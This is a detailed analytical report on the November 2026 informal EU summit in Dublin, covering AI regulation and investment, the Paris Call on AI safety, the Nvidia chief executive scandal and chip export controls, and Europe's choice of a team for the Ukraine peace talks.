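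Other experts want to move enforcement to a new EU digital agency (Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026)). An agency could be more independent than the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade and so has a reason to go easy on American companies. But creating one would require another EU law and probably take several years, so hiring more evaluators for the existing office would be quicker.

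Critics on both sides have a point, and the two problems are worse together. Careful companies pay lawyers to interpret strict rules, even though careless ones are unlikely to be checked. Finished standards and a regulator who answers questions would help the careful companies more than another round of exemptions.

### The Paris Call

The EU's rules apply only within its borders, but most of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese. Macron responded with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, Finland, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

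The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. The words "where appropriate" let a company decide when a model needs outside testing, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise of shared alerts is probably the most useful part, because companies and governments could act on it immediately if they agreed whom to tell and how fast.

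The EU could supply some of what the Call lacks. Google and Meta must follow the AI Act to sell their models in Europe, whether or not they sign anything in Paris. The European code of practice already has reporting deadlines that other countries could copy. The AI Office could also share what it learns about incidents with Canada or Britain, but it would need agreements to protect companies' trade secrets. None of this would cover models that developers keep out of the European market.

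A binding agreement would go further, and Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking one. Uuk reported that Finland and Norway are leading a campaign, supported by the EU and 20 other countries, for an international body to oversee AI safety. President Donald Trump has dismissed the existential risk from AI as a "hoax". In November the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw this as a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but warned that it would take time. A Democratic Congress could hold hearings and pass testing rules, but Trump might veto the rules, and Congress cannot negotiate a treaty without him.

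## What did the Nvidia scandal have to do with the summit?

The chief executive of [chipmaker] resigned on 12 November 2026, the day before the leaders met in Dublin. He had admitted to an affair with a former executive of [data-centre company], whom US officials suspected of spying for China. The US government was investigating her former company over the smuggling of [chipmaker]'s chips to China.

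Although the scandal was not on the leaders' formal agenda, it concerned them because Europe's planned data centres depend on Nvidia and because it had given the US Congress another reason to tighten the rules on who can buy the company's chips.

### From the first report to the resignation

According to *Diva Down* (Tangermann, 2026), the New York Times revealed the relationship in late October. On 8 November Nvidia announced that independent directors would investigate reports that Huang had been the target of "a foreign intelligence effort". The board said it still had confidence in him. In an email to staff the same day, Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate with the inquiry (Nvidia, *A Message to Our Company*).

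President Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was looking into the matter, but that he expected Huang to "be in good shape". He had spoken to Huang that day, according to the Associated Press' *FBI looking into Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's affair with alleged Chinese agent* (2026). Trump said Huang had told him he'd had no idea that the woman was a spy. Nvidia announced that its independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, on 10 November to run their inquiry.

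Huang resigned two days later. Nvidia gave no reason, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, connected it with two weeks of scandal. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over while the board looked for a permanent successor.

Nvidia's shares had already fallen on 9 November, by about 3% or more than 6% depending on the report, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026). On 12 November they were down more than 11% before the market opened, Tangermann reported. That is a loss of roughly $500 billion for a company worth about $4.5 trillion, but early prices can swing widely and this is not the closing figure. Technology shares fell worldwide that day, eNCA reported, although American markets were more exposed to AI than others.

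This was an awkward time for von der Leyen to ask private investors for most of €500 billion. But investors were reacting to the loss of the man who had led Nvidia for 33 years, so the fall is weak evidence about demand for AI or whether a European data centre would make money.

### What Huang has confirmed and what others allege

Huang's email confirmed that he had been unfaithful. It did not name Alice Huang, and it left the spying reports to the board's inquiry.

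US officials told The New York Times that the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang and that she had been sharing information with Beijing, according to Newsroom America, which drew on Newsweek's coverage. Intelligence agencies rarely publish how they know something, so the officials may have good evidence that outsiders cannot check. Newsweek considered it unproven that she was a spy or had gained any advantage for Beijing. China called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing", but it would probably have denied them even if they were true.

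The claim was still unproven in early December. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported more cautiously that US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, which does not necessarily mean she worked for it.

Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), he also said that the US government never gave him a defensive briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. His opinion of her is weak evidence, because he has an obvious interest in the matter and had told House members two days earlier that he was not aware of any Chinese intelligence interest in his technology.

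The missing briefing is harder to explain. The New York Times reported that Trump learned of the relationship and the suspicions about her before Huang joined him on a trip to China in May. If both accounts are right, the White House knew about a possible threat to the country's most valuable chip company, but nobody warned the man concerned.

It is also unclear whether any secrets leaked. The board said on 8 November that it had "no reason to believe" any had, but it was only just opening its inquiry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Alice Huang had unmonitored access at least once in China to his phone and computer, which held sensitive business information. The committee's Republican majority, which wrote the summary, was highly critical of Jensen Huang. Her access does not prove that she copied anything,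 but it makes the board's reassurance look premature.

### Megaspeed and the controls on chip exports

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly because China's military could use them. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, where American companies could sell such chips much more freely, and it became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. The suspicion is that some of the chips, or access to them, went to Chinese companies.

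Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed three ways around the controls in his opening statement at the hearing on 3 December, which appears in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*:

- Smugglers can buy servers legally in one country and ship them on to China.
- A company in a third country can buy chips on behalf of a Chinese one.
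- Chinese developers can use chips over the internet while the hardware stays in a country such as Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

Remote use is the hardest to police because customs officers can inspect shipments of servers but can't see who rents computing time on them. Remote use may also be legal in some cases, since the controls deal mainly with where a chip goes and who buys it.

In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He told the senators that he now believed, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules, and argued that it sells chips to computer makers and can't control everything that happens further down the supply chain.

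That defence is reasonable for a server that changes hands several times, but less convincing for Megaspeed, which Nvidia knew well. Huang told the senators that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, at least five months after Huang heard about the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

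*Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) includes two further allegations from news organisations. The Information reported that the relationship helped Chinese companies get at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips despite the controls. That is about €6.5 billion, more than the Commission's minimum estimate for the cost of an AI gigafactory. If the figure is right, the diversion was far too large for a few people smuggling chips in their luggage.

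Bloomberg reported that in late summer 2025, after Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called a senior Commerce Department official to ask whether the department's export-control bureau was involved. After the call, the bureau's staff faced limits on their investigation of Megaspeed, and the Justice Department eventually asked them to pause it. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter did not know about the affair. The order of events does not prove that his call caused the restrictions, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. But Democrats in Congress want to know whether Nvidia's influence also helped persuade the Trump administration to loosen export controls.

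### Huang's return and the hearings in Congress

On 23 November, after the Dublin summit, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back. He had been gone for 11 days. Only days before the vote, the board's chair had said that it "does not intend" to reinstate him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

Trump had publicly called for Jensen Huang's return the day before. After the vote, he cited the attorney general's assurance that nothing in the government's possession showed Huang had broken the law, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. That assurance was about Jensen Huang's own conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Alice Huang was a spy.

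Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The company's own inquiry was due to continue, so the board relied on Washington's word on a question that its lawyers had not finished investigating. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

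Three Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives said that a "brief internal investigation" did not answer the security questions (Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA*, 2026). House members then questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to Ruwitch (2026), *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*. He could not recall, among other things, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. Two days later, he was able to tell the senators about the concerns that came before the no-sell decision.

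Huang also disclosed at the Senate hearing that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Trump wrote during the hearing that the federal investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise".

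### Did the leaders discuss it?

An EU official told AFP that Nvidia was not officially on the leaders' agenda, but that nothing would prevent anyone from "bringing it up". The official thought the leaders would probably want to discuss what the scandal could mean for security, eNCA reported. AFP published these comments on the morning of the summit, and the leaders met in private, so the comments do not show whether any leader raised the subject.

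The scandal did not put AI on the leaders' agenda. Costa had been planning the discussion since the summer, and he sent his invitation five days before Nvidia opened its inquiry. The US order in June, which cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models, had already made dependence on American technology a pressing subject. At most, the resignation gave the leaders a new example to discuss.

A leader who wanted to raise the security side of the scandal could usefully ask whether a foreign intelligence service had learned anything about Nvidia's European customers, who share their plans with the company when they order chips. There is no public evidence of this, but in mid-November nobody outside the investigations could rule it out. The leader could also usefully ask how the United States would respond if it found that data centres in friendly countries were supplying China.

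### What the affair means for relying on one supplier

The resignation posed little immediate danger to Europe's chip supply. When Huang left, Nvidia said it expected to meet its commitments to customers without interruption. Nvidia had an incentive to say this, but it was also likely to be true, because the resignation would not halt production at TSMC's factories in Taiwan and customers order chips many months ahead. The June order was more serious because it took effect immediately.

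The affair is a better argument for a second supplier than for a European one. If Nvidia got into lasting trouble, a data centre in Finland or Spain could turn to AMD, though it would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. AMD is American too, so switching would protect the buyer from Nvidia's problems but not from a decision by the US government. A European chip maker would help with the second risk, but it could still be spied on. ASML said in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology.

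European governments may have learned more from Huang's return than from his departure. Nvidia's board took advice from the US government on who should run the company, and the president and vice president both got involved. European customers had no comparable say. This makes it harder to treat Nvidia as an ordinary private supplier that will stay out of disputes between governments, though it does not show that Washington can direct Nvidia's sales beyond what export law already allows.

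Nvidia's influence in Washington has sometimes helped European buyers, though. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 EU members, largely to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Nvidia campaigned against the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Nvidia's chief executive will find it harder to argue against the next such rule because he cannot recall his dealings with Megaspeed.

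Congress may well write an export-control law. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), published on 4 December, two House chairmen called for one before the end of the year. They have reason to hurry because the Democrats take over both houses in January, but the senators of both parties who questioned Huang were just as angry about the smuggling. According to the committee, even Huang accepted the need for strong licensing rules.

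A law aimed only at smuggling into China would probably create some paperwork for Europeans. One that also covered remote access could require data centres everywhere, including the planned gigafactories, to check who rents their chips. The companies bidding for the four medium sites have until February 2027 to submit their prices, and by then they may have a better idea of what Congress will require.

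## How did Ukraine take over part of the summit?

Ukraine was on the agenda in Dublin because Russia and the United States had just said that Europe could join the peace talks, and the Europeans had not decided whom to send. By the evening of 13 November, the leaders had agreed on a team from the EU institutions and five countries. The dispute took many of the day's headlines, and probably some of the leaders' time, away from AI, though both outside guests still spoke about AI.

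### Why it came up that week

Russian, Ukrainian and American envoys held talks in Abu Dhabi in the week of the summit. Moscow and Kyiv both reported some progress, but there was no sign of a breakthrough on territory, according to *EU Selects 5 Nations to Represent Europe at Ukraine Talks*, a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu. Reuters wrote that representatives of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the EU attended. Associated Press' *The European Union says Europe will send a team of diplomats* (2026) placed the Europeans in discussions "nearby", which suggests that they were not in the main talks.

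On 12 November Steve Witkoff, President Trump's special envoy, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, were in Moscow to see Vladimir Putin. Witkoff said afterwards that the three-way talks would expand to include Europe (Meduza, *‘You could even have a TV show about it’*, 2026). The two men then flew to Ireland, where Zelensky was attending the European Political Community, and met him that day at Casement Aerodrome, a military airfield outside Dublin (The Irish Times, *Europe’s tricky path on Ukraine*, 2026). Kushner said that "we cannot conclude this deal without the Europeans being at the table" and that Putin was willing to try it.

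Costa had called Friday's meeting to discuss AI. According to Stanciuc, the organisers added Ukraine after the American envoys arrived. A senior EU official expected the leaders to discuss Europe's role in the negotiations and the security guarantees it could offer Ukraine in a ceasefire.

The leaders might well have raised the subject anyway, because they had been looking for a representative for weeks. The search intensified after Witkoff met Putin in St Petersburg on 21 October, according to Meduza's *EU looks for someone to lead talks with Putin* (2026). The envoys' visit gave them a reason to decide quickly.

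Putin wanted NATO troops to pull back from Russia's borders and European forces to stay out of Ukraine, and European governments feared that Trump would accept terms that weakened their own defences. Macron argued in Dublin that only Europe now supported Ukraine. After Thursday's meeting, his office published a declaration in which 40 European countries insisted that any matter affecting European security "should be decided with the Europeans".

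Russia had long objected to a European role because European countries fund and supply Ukraine's war effort. By Thursday the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was instead complaining that Europe must first name someone for the role. "The Europeans squabble like spiders in a jar," he said (Associated Press). The Europeans had indeed not agreed on anyone, though Peskov had an interest in making them look hopeless.

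### One envoy or several?

Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wanted a single envoy. She complained that there were "too many different groupings discussing the issue" and that countries acting alone could damage European interests. One of her examples was an October call to Putin by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Keating (2026) reports in *EU foreign policy died in Dublin on Friday* that Zelensky also suggested Europe should ideally pick one person.

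EU governments disagreed about who should talk to Putin on the EU's behalf. Коммерсантъ's *Politico* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of reporting by Politico, described three camps on the morning of the summit. The largest supported Costa, a second wanted negotiators from France and Germany, and the smallest supported Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. In October, *Хто говоритиме з Путіним від ЄС* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site h.ua, had set out the case for several people. The table combines these accounts with objections from politicians and diplomats.

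| Option | Case for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| António Costa | His post makes him widely acceptable; he has a channel to the Kremlin | France and Germany did not want Brussels to speak for everyone |
| French and German negotiators | Both countries already had a place in the diplomacy | Other governments would depend on two large ones |
| Kaja Kallas | Foreign policy is her job | Some diplomats thought her too openly hostile to Russia to negotiate |
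| Alexander Stubb | Good relations with Trump; Finland's long experience of Russia | Meloni had criticised his call to Putin |
| Ursula von der Leyen | She has negotiated with Trump on trade | Putin reportedly refused to deal with her |

Czech President Petr Pavel said that Putin refused to talk to von der Leyen, Kallas and Macron. He thought Europe should choose a person or group to represent it, not necessarily from the EU or NATO. Other names in circulation included Merz and Støre, according to *Vem ska företräda Europa mot Putin* (Brors, 2026). Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal wanted Costa and Kallas to represent Europe together, according to InoSMI's *Неужто Каллас?* (2026), a Russian translation of a Politico report.

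Martin, the host, said the representation "can't just be European Union", because Britain and Norway are among Ukraine's important supporters but are not in the EU. An EU official could not speak for the British army, and much of what Europe had to offer was military. This was a strong argument for a team, or at least for an envoy whom Britain had helped to choose.

A single envoy can build a relationship with Russia more easily than a team can, and can answer a proposal without first consulting six colleagues. Russia would also have fewer chances to play Europeans off against one another. But national governments would have to supply the troops and money behind any European promise, and an envoy who had to consult Paris, Berlin and London before agreeing to anything important would lose much of the speed advantage.

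Merz told reporters that Europe should refuse to discuss a broad agreement on its "security architecture", meaning its alliances and troop deployments. Russian officials wanted such an agreement before dealing with the details of the war. Before the 2022 invasion, Russia had demanded that NATO withdraw its forces from countries that joined after 1997. Merz called the Kremlin's latest comments "the same old game" and said that Europe already had a security architecture. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, considered such talks "a trap", and Kallas thought they would distract from the need for a ceasefire.

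Kushner, however, had said in Moscow the day before that he had begun discussing that architecture with European partners. The leaders therefore needed to agree on what their representatives could say as well as who they would be, and they made more progress on choosing the representatives.

### The team they chose

On arrival, Martin had hoped for a final decision "within the next week or two", but it came that afternoon. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported Costa's announcement just before 6 p.m. in Dublin. The team would consist of the EU institutions and the E5, a group of large military powers: Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. All five belong to the Coalition of the Willing, a group of countries led by Britain and France that have promised to support Ukraine.

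Euronews' *EU brings Italy and Poland into peace talks* (2026) reported that the leaders declined to appoint a single envoy. Meloni had wanted one, but she did secure a seat for Italy, and France and Germany kept theirs. Costa's institution also got a seat. He defended the format as "ultimately a team effort" and compared it with the small groups that the United States and Ukraine already used (The Brussels Times' *Europe picks its team for peace talks on Ukraine* (2026)).

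EU officials expected each of the five countries to send its national security adviser, and the Commission and the European Council to send delegates. They also expected NATO to take part. The Brussels Times reported that nobody had named the individuals by that evening.

Costa also limited what the team could discuss. He said that only Ukraine could decide about its territory and sovereignty, while the Coalition of the Willing would work out security guarantees in close coordination with NATO (Xinhua). The EU would contribute to Ukraine's path to membership, its reconstruction and its long-term prosperity.

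Costa said the leaders had agreed on the team, but the European Council's written summary called it a proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026). The summary added that the team would help organise the EU's contribution in cooperation with all member countries. The cautious wording suits an informal meeting and may have reassured the 23 EU countries without a seat of their own.

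### Who objected

Kallas made her own case on the day of the summit, saying all the member countries had agreed that "I’m the one who is representing Europe in foreign and security policies". She had a good legal argument, because the EU treaties put the high representative, her formal title, in charge of foreign and security policy. They give Costa's post the job of speaking for the EU to other countries' leaders.

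Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Kallas's home country, Estonia, made the same point the next day in *Who speaks for Europe?* (2026). He noted that the Financial Times had counted seven members on the team, the New York Times six, and Politico "five plus two", and concluded that "a team that cannot be counted will not be heard". He also thought the team would be less stable than Kallas, whose term runs until 2029, because three of the five national leaders faced elections in 2027. Keating was angrier, and wrote that he would resign if he were Kallas.

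Their most serious objection is that the leaders passed over Kallas partly because Moscow disliked her. If Russia can rule out a European negotiator by calling her hostile, it has won a concession before the talks begin. The counterargument is that a negotiator whom Putin refuses to meet cannot negotiate much. It is also unclear how much Moscow's opinion affected the decision, since Kallas would have been hard to choose anyway, given Britain's role and the fact that France and Germany wanted to keep their seats.

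The governments left out said less in public than the commentators did. They had some reason to complain, because Poland is the only EU country bordering Russia that got its own seat. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have to rely on the EU delegates and the five to speak for them. But Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wanted to avoid unnecessary concessions to Russia, so he may represent their views fairly well.

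### What has become of the team

Three weeks later the team had worked with the Americans but had not yet negotiated with Russia. On 30 November Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, offered to receive European representatives in Moscow if they made their position clear. He said Russia would not stop fighting during the talks. The next day Peskov said Europe had still not formally named its negotiators, according to the Chinese news report *欧洲集体表态* (观察者网, 2026).

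On 4 December the five countries' security advisers, senior EU and NATO representatives and Ukrainian negotiators met online with Witkoff, Kushner and General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of US forces in Europe. In a joint statement, the Europeans and Ukrainians said they were "fully aligned and fully prepared" for peace talks and asked Russia to agree on a date (Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026)). Kushner wrote separately that the United States, Ukraine and Europe were preparing a common position, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported on 5 December. Russia had not replied by then.

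The format chosen in Dublin has therefore survived its first weeks. It is harder to tell whether its members can bargain as one team, because agreeing on a statement that calls for talks is much easier than agreeing on what to give up in them.

### Did AI lose time or only attention?

AI clearly lost attention. On the morning of the summit, Euronews wrote that the row over the envoy had "hijacked" the meeting, but this was a forecast, since it published the article at 6 a.m. Dublin time, before the meeting began. That afternoon, Bonse (2026) wrote in *Informeller EU-Gipfel in Dublin* that the war was overshadowing the meeting. Its headline said the EU countries couldn't put together a negotiating team, shortly before Costa announced one.

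The best evidence that AI discussions lost time is a Politico report by Vinocur (2026), which InoSMI translated as *Европа рвется на переговоры по Украине*. He wrote that the leaders had gathered to talk about AI but that the conversation turned to something else from the start. That probably describes the mood in Dublin accurately, but it is weaker evidence of how long the leaders spent on each subject, because the sessions were private and leaders do much of their bargaining over appointments in corridors and small groups.

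The known timetable suggests a smaller loss to the AI discussions. The leaders' planned conversations with Mensch and Hinton both took place. The organisers added a difficult subject to a one-day meeting, which must have taken time from something, and AI was the only other main subject. But no published schedule shows how long the leaders spent on either subject, or that they cut an AI session short.

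At the closing press conference, Costa and von der Leyen discussed both AI and Ukraine. Von der Leyen gave her estimate of €500 billion, which news agencies in several countries reported. Xinhua's summary of the day covered AI first and Ukraine second. Readers who wanted to know about the AI discussion could find coverage of it, but many others would have seen only that Europe had picked a team for the peace talks.

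More time would probably not have produced a decision on AI, because leaders could not take one at an informal meeting and their disagreement over the EU budget was too deep to settle in an extra hour or two. The loss of public attention may have mattered more, because Costa holds informal meetings to give a subject political momentum, and governments feel less pressure to follow up on a discussion that few voters heard about.

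Ukraine also competed with AI for money. In Dublin, von der Leyen promised to present a plan for Ukraine's 2027 funding gap before the leaders' next meeting. The agenda for that meeting had a separate item on financing for Ukraine but none on AI.

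## What did the leaders agree, and what has followed?

In Dublin the 27 leaders agreed in general terms that Europe should invest more in AI and depend less on foreign suppliers. They issued no written conclusions and set no amounts or targets. Costa said they would return to the subject on 5 February 2027. By early December most of the follow-up had come from the Commission. The leaders had met once more, without AI on their agenda.

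### What came out of the meeting

The Dublin summit produced only closing remarks from Costa and von der Leyen and a summary on the European Council's website. Officials write these summaries, and the leaders don't negotiate the wording. Formal summits produce a text that anyone can check, such as the numbered conclusions that the European Council (2026) circulated on the day its June 2026 meeting ended.

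According to EconoTimes, the summary covered investment, infrastructure, clean energy, the use of AI by companies and public administrations, security, public trust and jobs. This list of topics doesn't show that the leaders agreed on any of them. Costa's remarks went further, but he had called the meeting and had reason to present it as a success.

| Item | Who was behind it | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
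| More investment in AI, fewer critical dependencies | The 27 leaders | General agreement, with no text or amount |
| European team for the Ukraine talks | The 27 leaders, according to Costa | A "proposal" in the official summary |
| Return to AI on 5 February 2027 | Costa | Firm, because he sets the agenda |
| AI as a central theme of the 2027 Social Summit | Costa | An announced plan |
| First plans for AI in selected industries within two weeks | The Commission | A promise that it could keep alone |
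| Proposal on financing technological sovereignty | The Commission | A promise to propose, not to pay |
| At least €500 billion of investment | The Commission | An estimate |
| Completion of the Savings and Investments Union | Von der Leyen | A wish that needs new laws |
| Computing power, capital and customers for European AI companies | Macron | A wish |
| EU-level response to serious AI incidents | Estonia and Finland | A request with no public answer |

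The table leaves out von der Leyen's view that the leaders shared a will to finance technological sovereignty. She may have been right, but that shared will did not help them agree on a budget two weeks later.

### Supervision and international cooperation

Costa said that no AI strategy could succeed without public trust, and that this trust required clear supervision of AI's risks, Anadolu Ajansı reported. The point was slightly awkward because 16 of the 27 governments had still not formally named their authorities under the AI Act. In the published accounts of his remarks, he doesn't urge those governments to act faster.

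He also wanted the EU to use its experience with AI rules to shape global standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The United States is due to chair the G7 in 2027, and given Trump's view of AI risk, a strong G7 agreement on safety looks unlikely that year. Britain, which hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, is due to chair the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include China, Russia and the United States. The EU can speak in the UN General Assembly but has no vote there, so it depends on its member countries to vote together.

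### The return to AI in February 2027

The February 2027 discussion will take place at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium, according to EconoTimes. Formal European Councils normally meet in Brussels, and the leaders held an informal retreat on competitiveness at the castle in February 2026. The 2027 meeting is therefore almost certainly informal too, and would not normally produce conclusions either.

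Such a meeting can still lead to formal decisions, as the 2026 retreat did. In *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*, Costa (2026) described the retreat as "strategic brainstorming" that had prepared the way for concrete actions in March. Five weeks later, the leaders held a formal meeting on 19 March and endorsed "One Europe, One Market", a plan for the EU economy with deadlines running to the end of 2027 (Costa, 2026). If AI follows the same route, the first conclusions based on the Dublin discussion would come in the spring of 2027. The leaders could add a paragraph on AI to their December conclusions, but the budget and Ukraine will probably take up most of that meeting.

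Under the EU treaties, Costa works with the president of the Commission to prepare the leaders' meetings, based on work by ministers. In practice, his staff will write another steering note and the Commission will supply most of the figures and proposals. Lithuania, which takes over the rotating presidency in January, will chair the ministers' negotiations on the Cloud and AI Development Act.

Costa's reported remarks did not include a list of papers that had to be ready by February. Other timetables give some idea of what the leaders could have in front of them:

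- Bids for the four medium gigafactories are due on 4 February, the day before the meeting. Von der Leyen should at last be able to tell the leaders how many companies want to build one, though not which bids are any good.
- The Commission will have had two months to review the industrial AI blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe delivered on 30 November.
- If the leaders agree on the long-term budget in December, they will know roughly how much EU money there is for technology. Without a deal, they will again be discussing investment without knowing what they can spend.

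The budget matters most of these. A leader can support almost any AI programme while nobody knows what it will replace.

### Which "next meeting" did von der Leyen mean?

Von der Leyen promised to present her financing proposal "at the next meeting", as Xinhua's English report put it. Anadolu Ajansı used the same phrase in Turkish, and neither report specifies which meeting she meant. The Austrian agency APA reported the promise in Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) without mentioning a meeting.

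She could have meant the European Council of 26 and 27 November, the leaders' next meeting, or the one in February, when they were next due to discuss AI. November is more likely, because in the same press conference she promised a plan for Ukraine's funding gap before the next European Council, which clearly meant the November one. The Commission also announced its Sovereign Tech Equity Fund on 25 November, the day before the leaders met.

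However, the fund would cover only a small part of the €500 billion, so the "ambitious" proposal would be modest if it contained nothing else. It is reasonable to expect a more complete proposal in February, but she has not publicly committed to that date.

### AI at the 2027 Social Summit

Costa said that AI's effects on society would be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit in 2027. The EU holds these summits every few years, in addition to its regular talks with employers and trade unions. At Gothenburg in 2017, EU institutions proclaimed 20 social principles, on subjects such as fair wages and access to health care. At Porto in 2021, which Costa hosted as Portugal's prime minister, the leaders backed three targets for 2030: 78% of working-age adults in employment, 60% of adults in training every year, and at least 15 million fewer people at risk of poverty.

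In Dublin he brought up the labour market and whether Europe could sustain its "social model", meaning its public pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. About half of tax revenue in the EU comes from taxes and social contributions on work. If AI replaced many workers, governments would collect less of that money just as more people needed benefits, but if it made workers more productive and better paid, the system would be easier to fund. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger, and the answer may differ between countries with the same technology.

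A Social Summit could set targets for retraining, for example, but the EU has little power to do more on its own because national governments decide most taxes and benefits. The EU can, however, set minimum rules for working conditions, and has already done so for people who work through apps such as Uber. Under a 2024 law, a person, not just an algorithm, must decide whether to suspend or close such a worker's account. Extending this protection to warehouses and offices would be a more concrete result than another declaration, though employers would object to the cost.

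### The weeks after Dublin

#### The Apply AI Summit

The Commission held its Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November. It marked one year of the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services with about €1 billion from existing EU programmes. The European Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, published the day before, put expected attendance at nearly 1,000 in person and another 2,500 online. Virkkunen was to present an award to three start-ups.

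This was a trade event that the Commission had planned long before the leaders met. It focused on getting companies to use AI, which the Commission can encourage without waiting for the next budget. It covered ten industries and the public sector.

In Dublin, von der Leyen had promised plans for a shorter list. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the Commission was working on five industries where AI could create the most value and would publish the first results in two weeks. Snabe's blueprint came 17 days later and named six. It is very probably what she had in mind, since EUbusiness described it as covering the industries where AI's potential is greatest. She therefore more or less kept her promise, although the blueprint contains an adviser's recommendations, which the Commission has not adopted.

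#### Ministers and officials

National ministers produced the clearest text on AI in these weeks. On 19 November they approved conclusions on the skills people of all ages need to use AI critically and responsibly, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). Officials usually negotiate such conclusions for weeks, so the summit six days earlier probably had little influence on them. The conclusions are not binding, and education is mainly a national matter.

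The AI Board, where national officials coordinate how they apply the AI Act, met on 18 November with Ireland in the chair. It discussed recent developments in AI technology and policy, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). This meeting was also routine and would have gone ahead without the summit.

#### The November European Council

AI was not on the agenda for 26 and 27 November, and it does not appear in Xinhua's *EU leaders weigh smaller long-term budget, Ukraine funding at Brussels summit* (2026). The leaders could still have mentioned it in private, since several countries wanted the next budget to give more weight to competitiveness. But they failed to agree on any budget, and the headline of Euronews' *The art of no deal* (2026) referred to the meeting's "spectacular dysfunction".

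AI spending will be hard to protect because meeting two of the objections would leave less for the European Competitiveness Fund. Merz said the total was still too high, and the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, complained that the proposal gave member states too small a share.

#### Costa's speech in Brussels

Costa spoke about AI again at the start of December, at an event for EuroComment, which publishes detailed accounts of European Council meetings. The Brussels Times reported that he said AI raised questions about democracy, privacy, security, employment and human dignity. He wanted a "human-centred approach" that combined innovation with fundamental rights, regulation and international cooperation, and he repeated the plan for the Social Summit.

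The reported speech contained no new commitment. Its emphasis differed slightly from that of his invitation to Dublin, which put competitiveness and sovereignty first. He may have been adapting to an audience interested in institutions, so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference.

He also argued that the European Council should focus on strategic priorities and the hardest political disagreements, and make sure EU institutions and national governments act on its conclusions. The leaders' work on AI does not yet meet that standard, because the Dublin meeting produced no conclusions to act on.

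### What did critics find missing?

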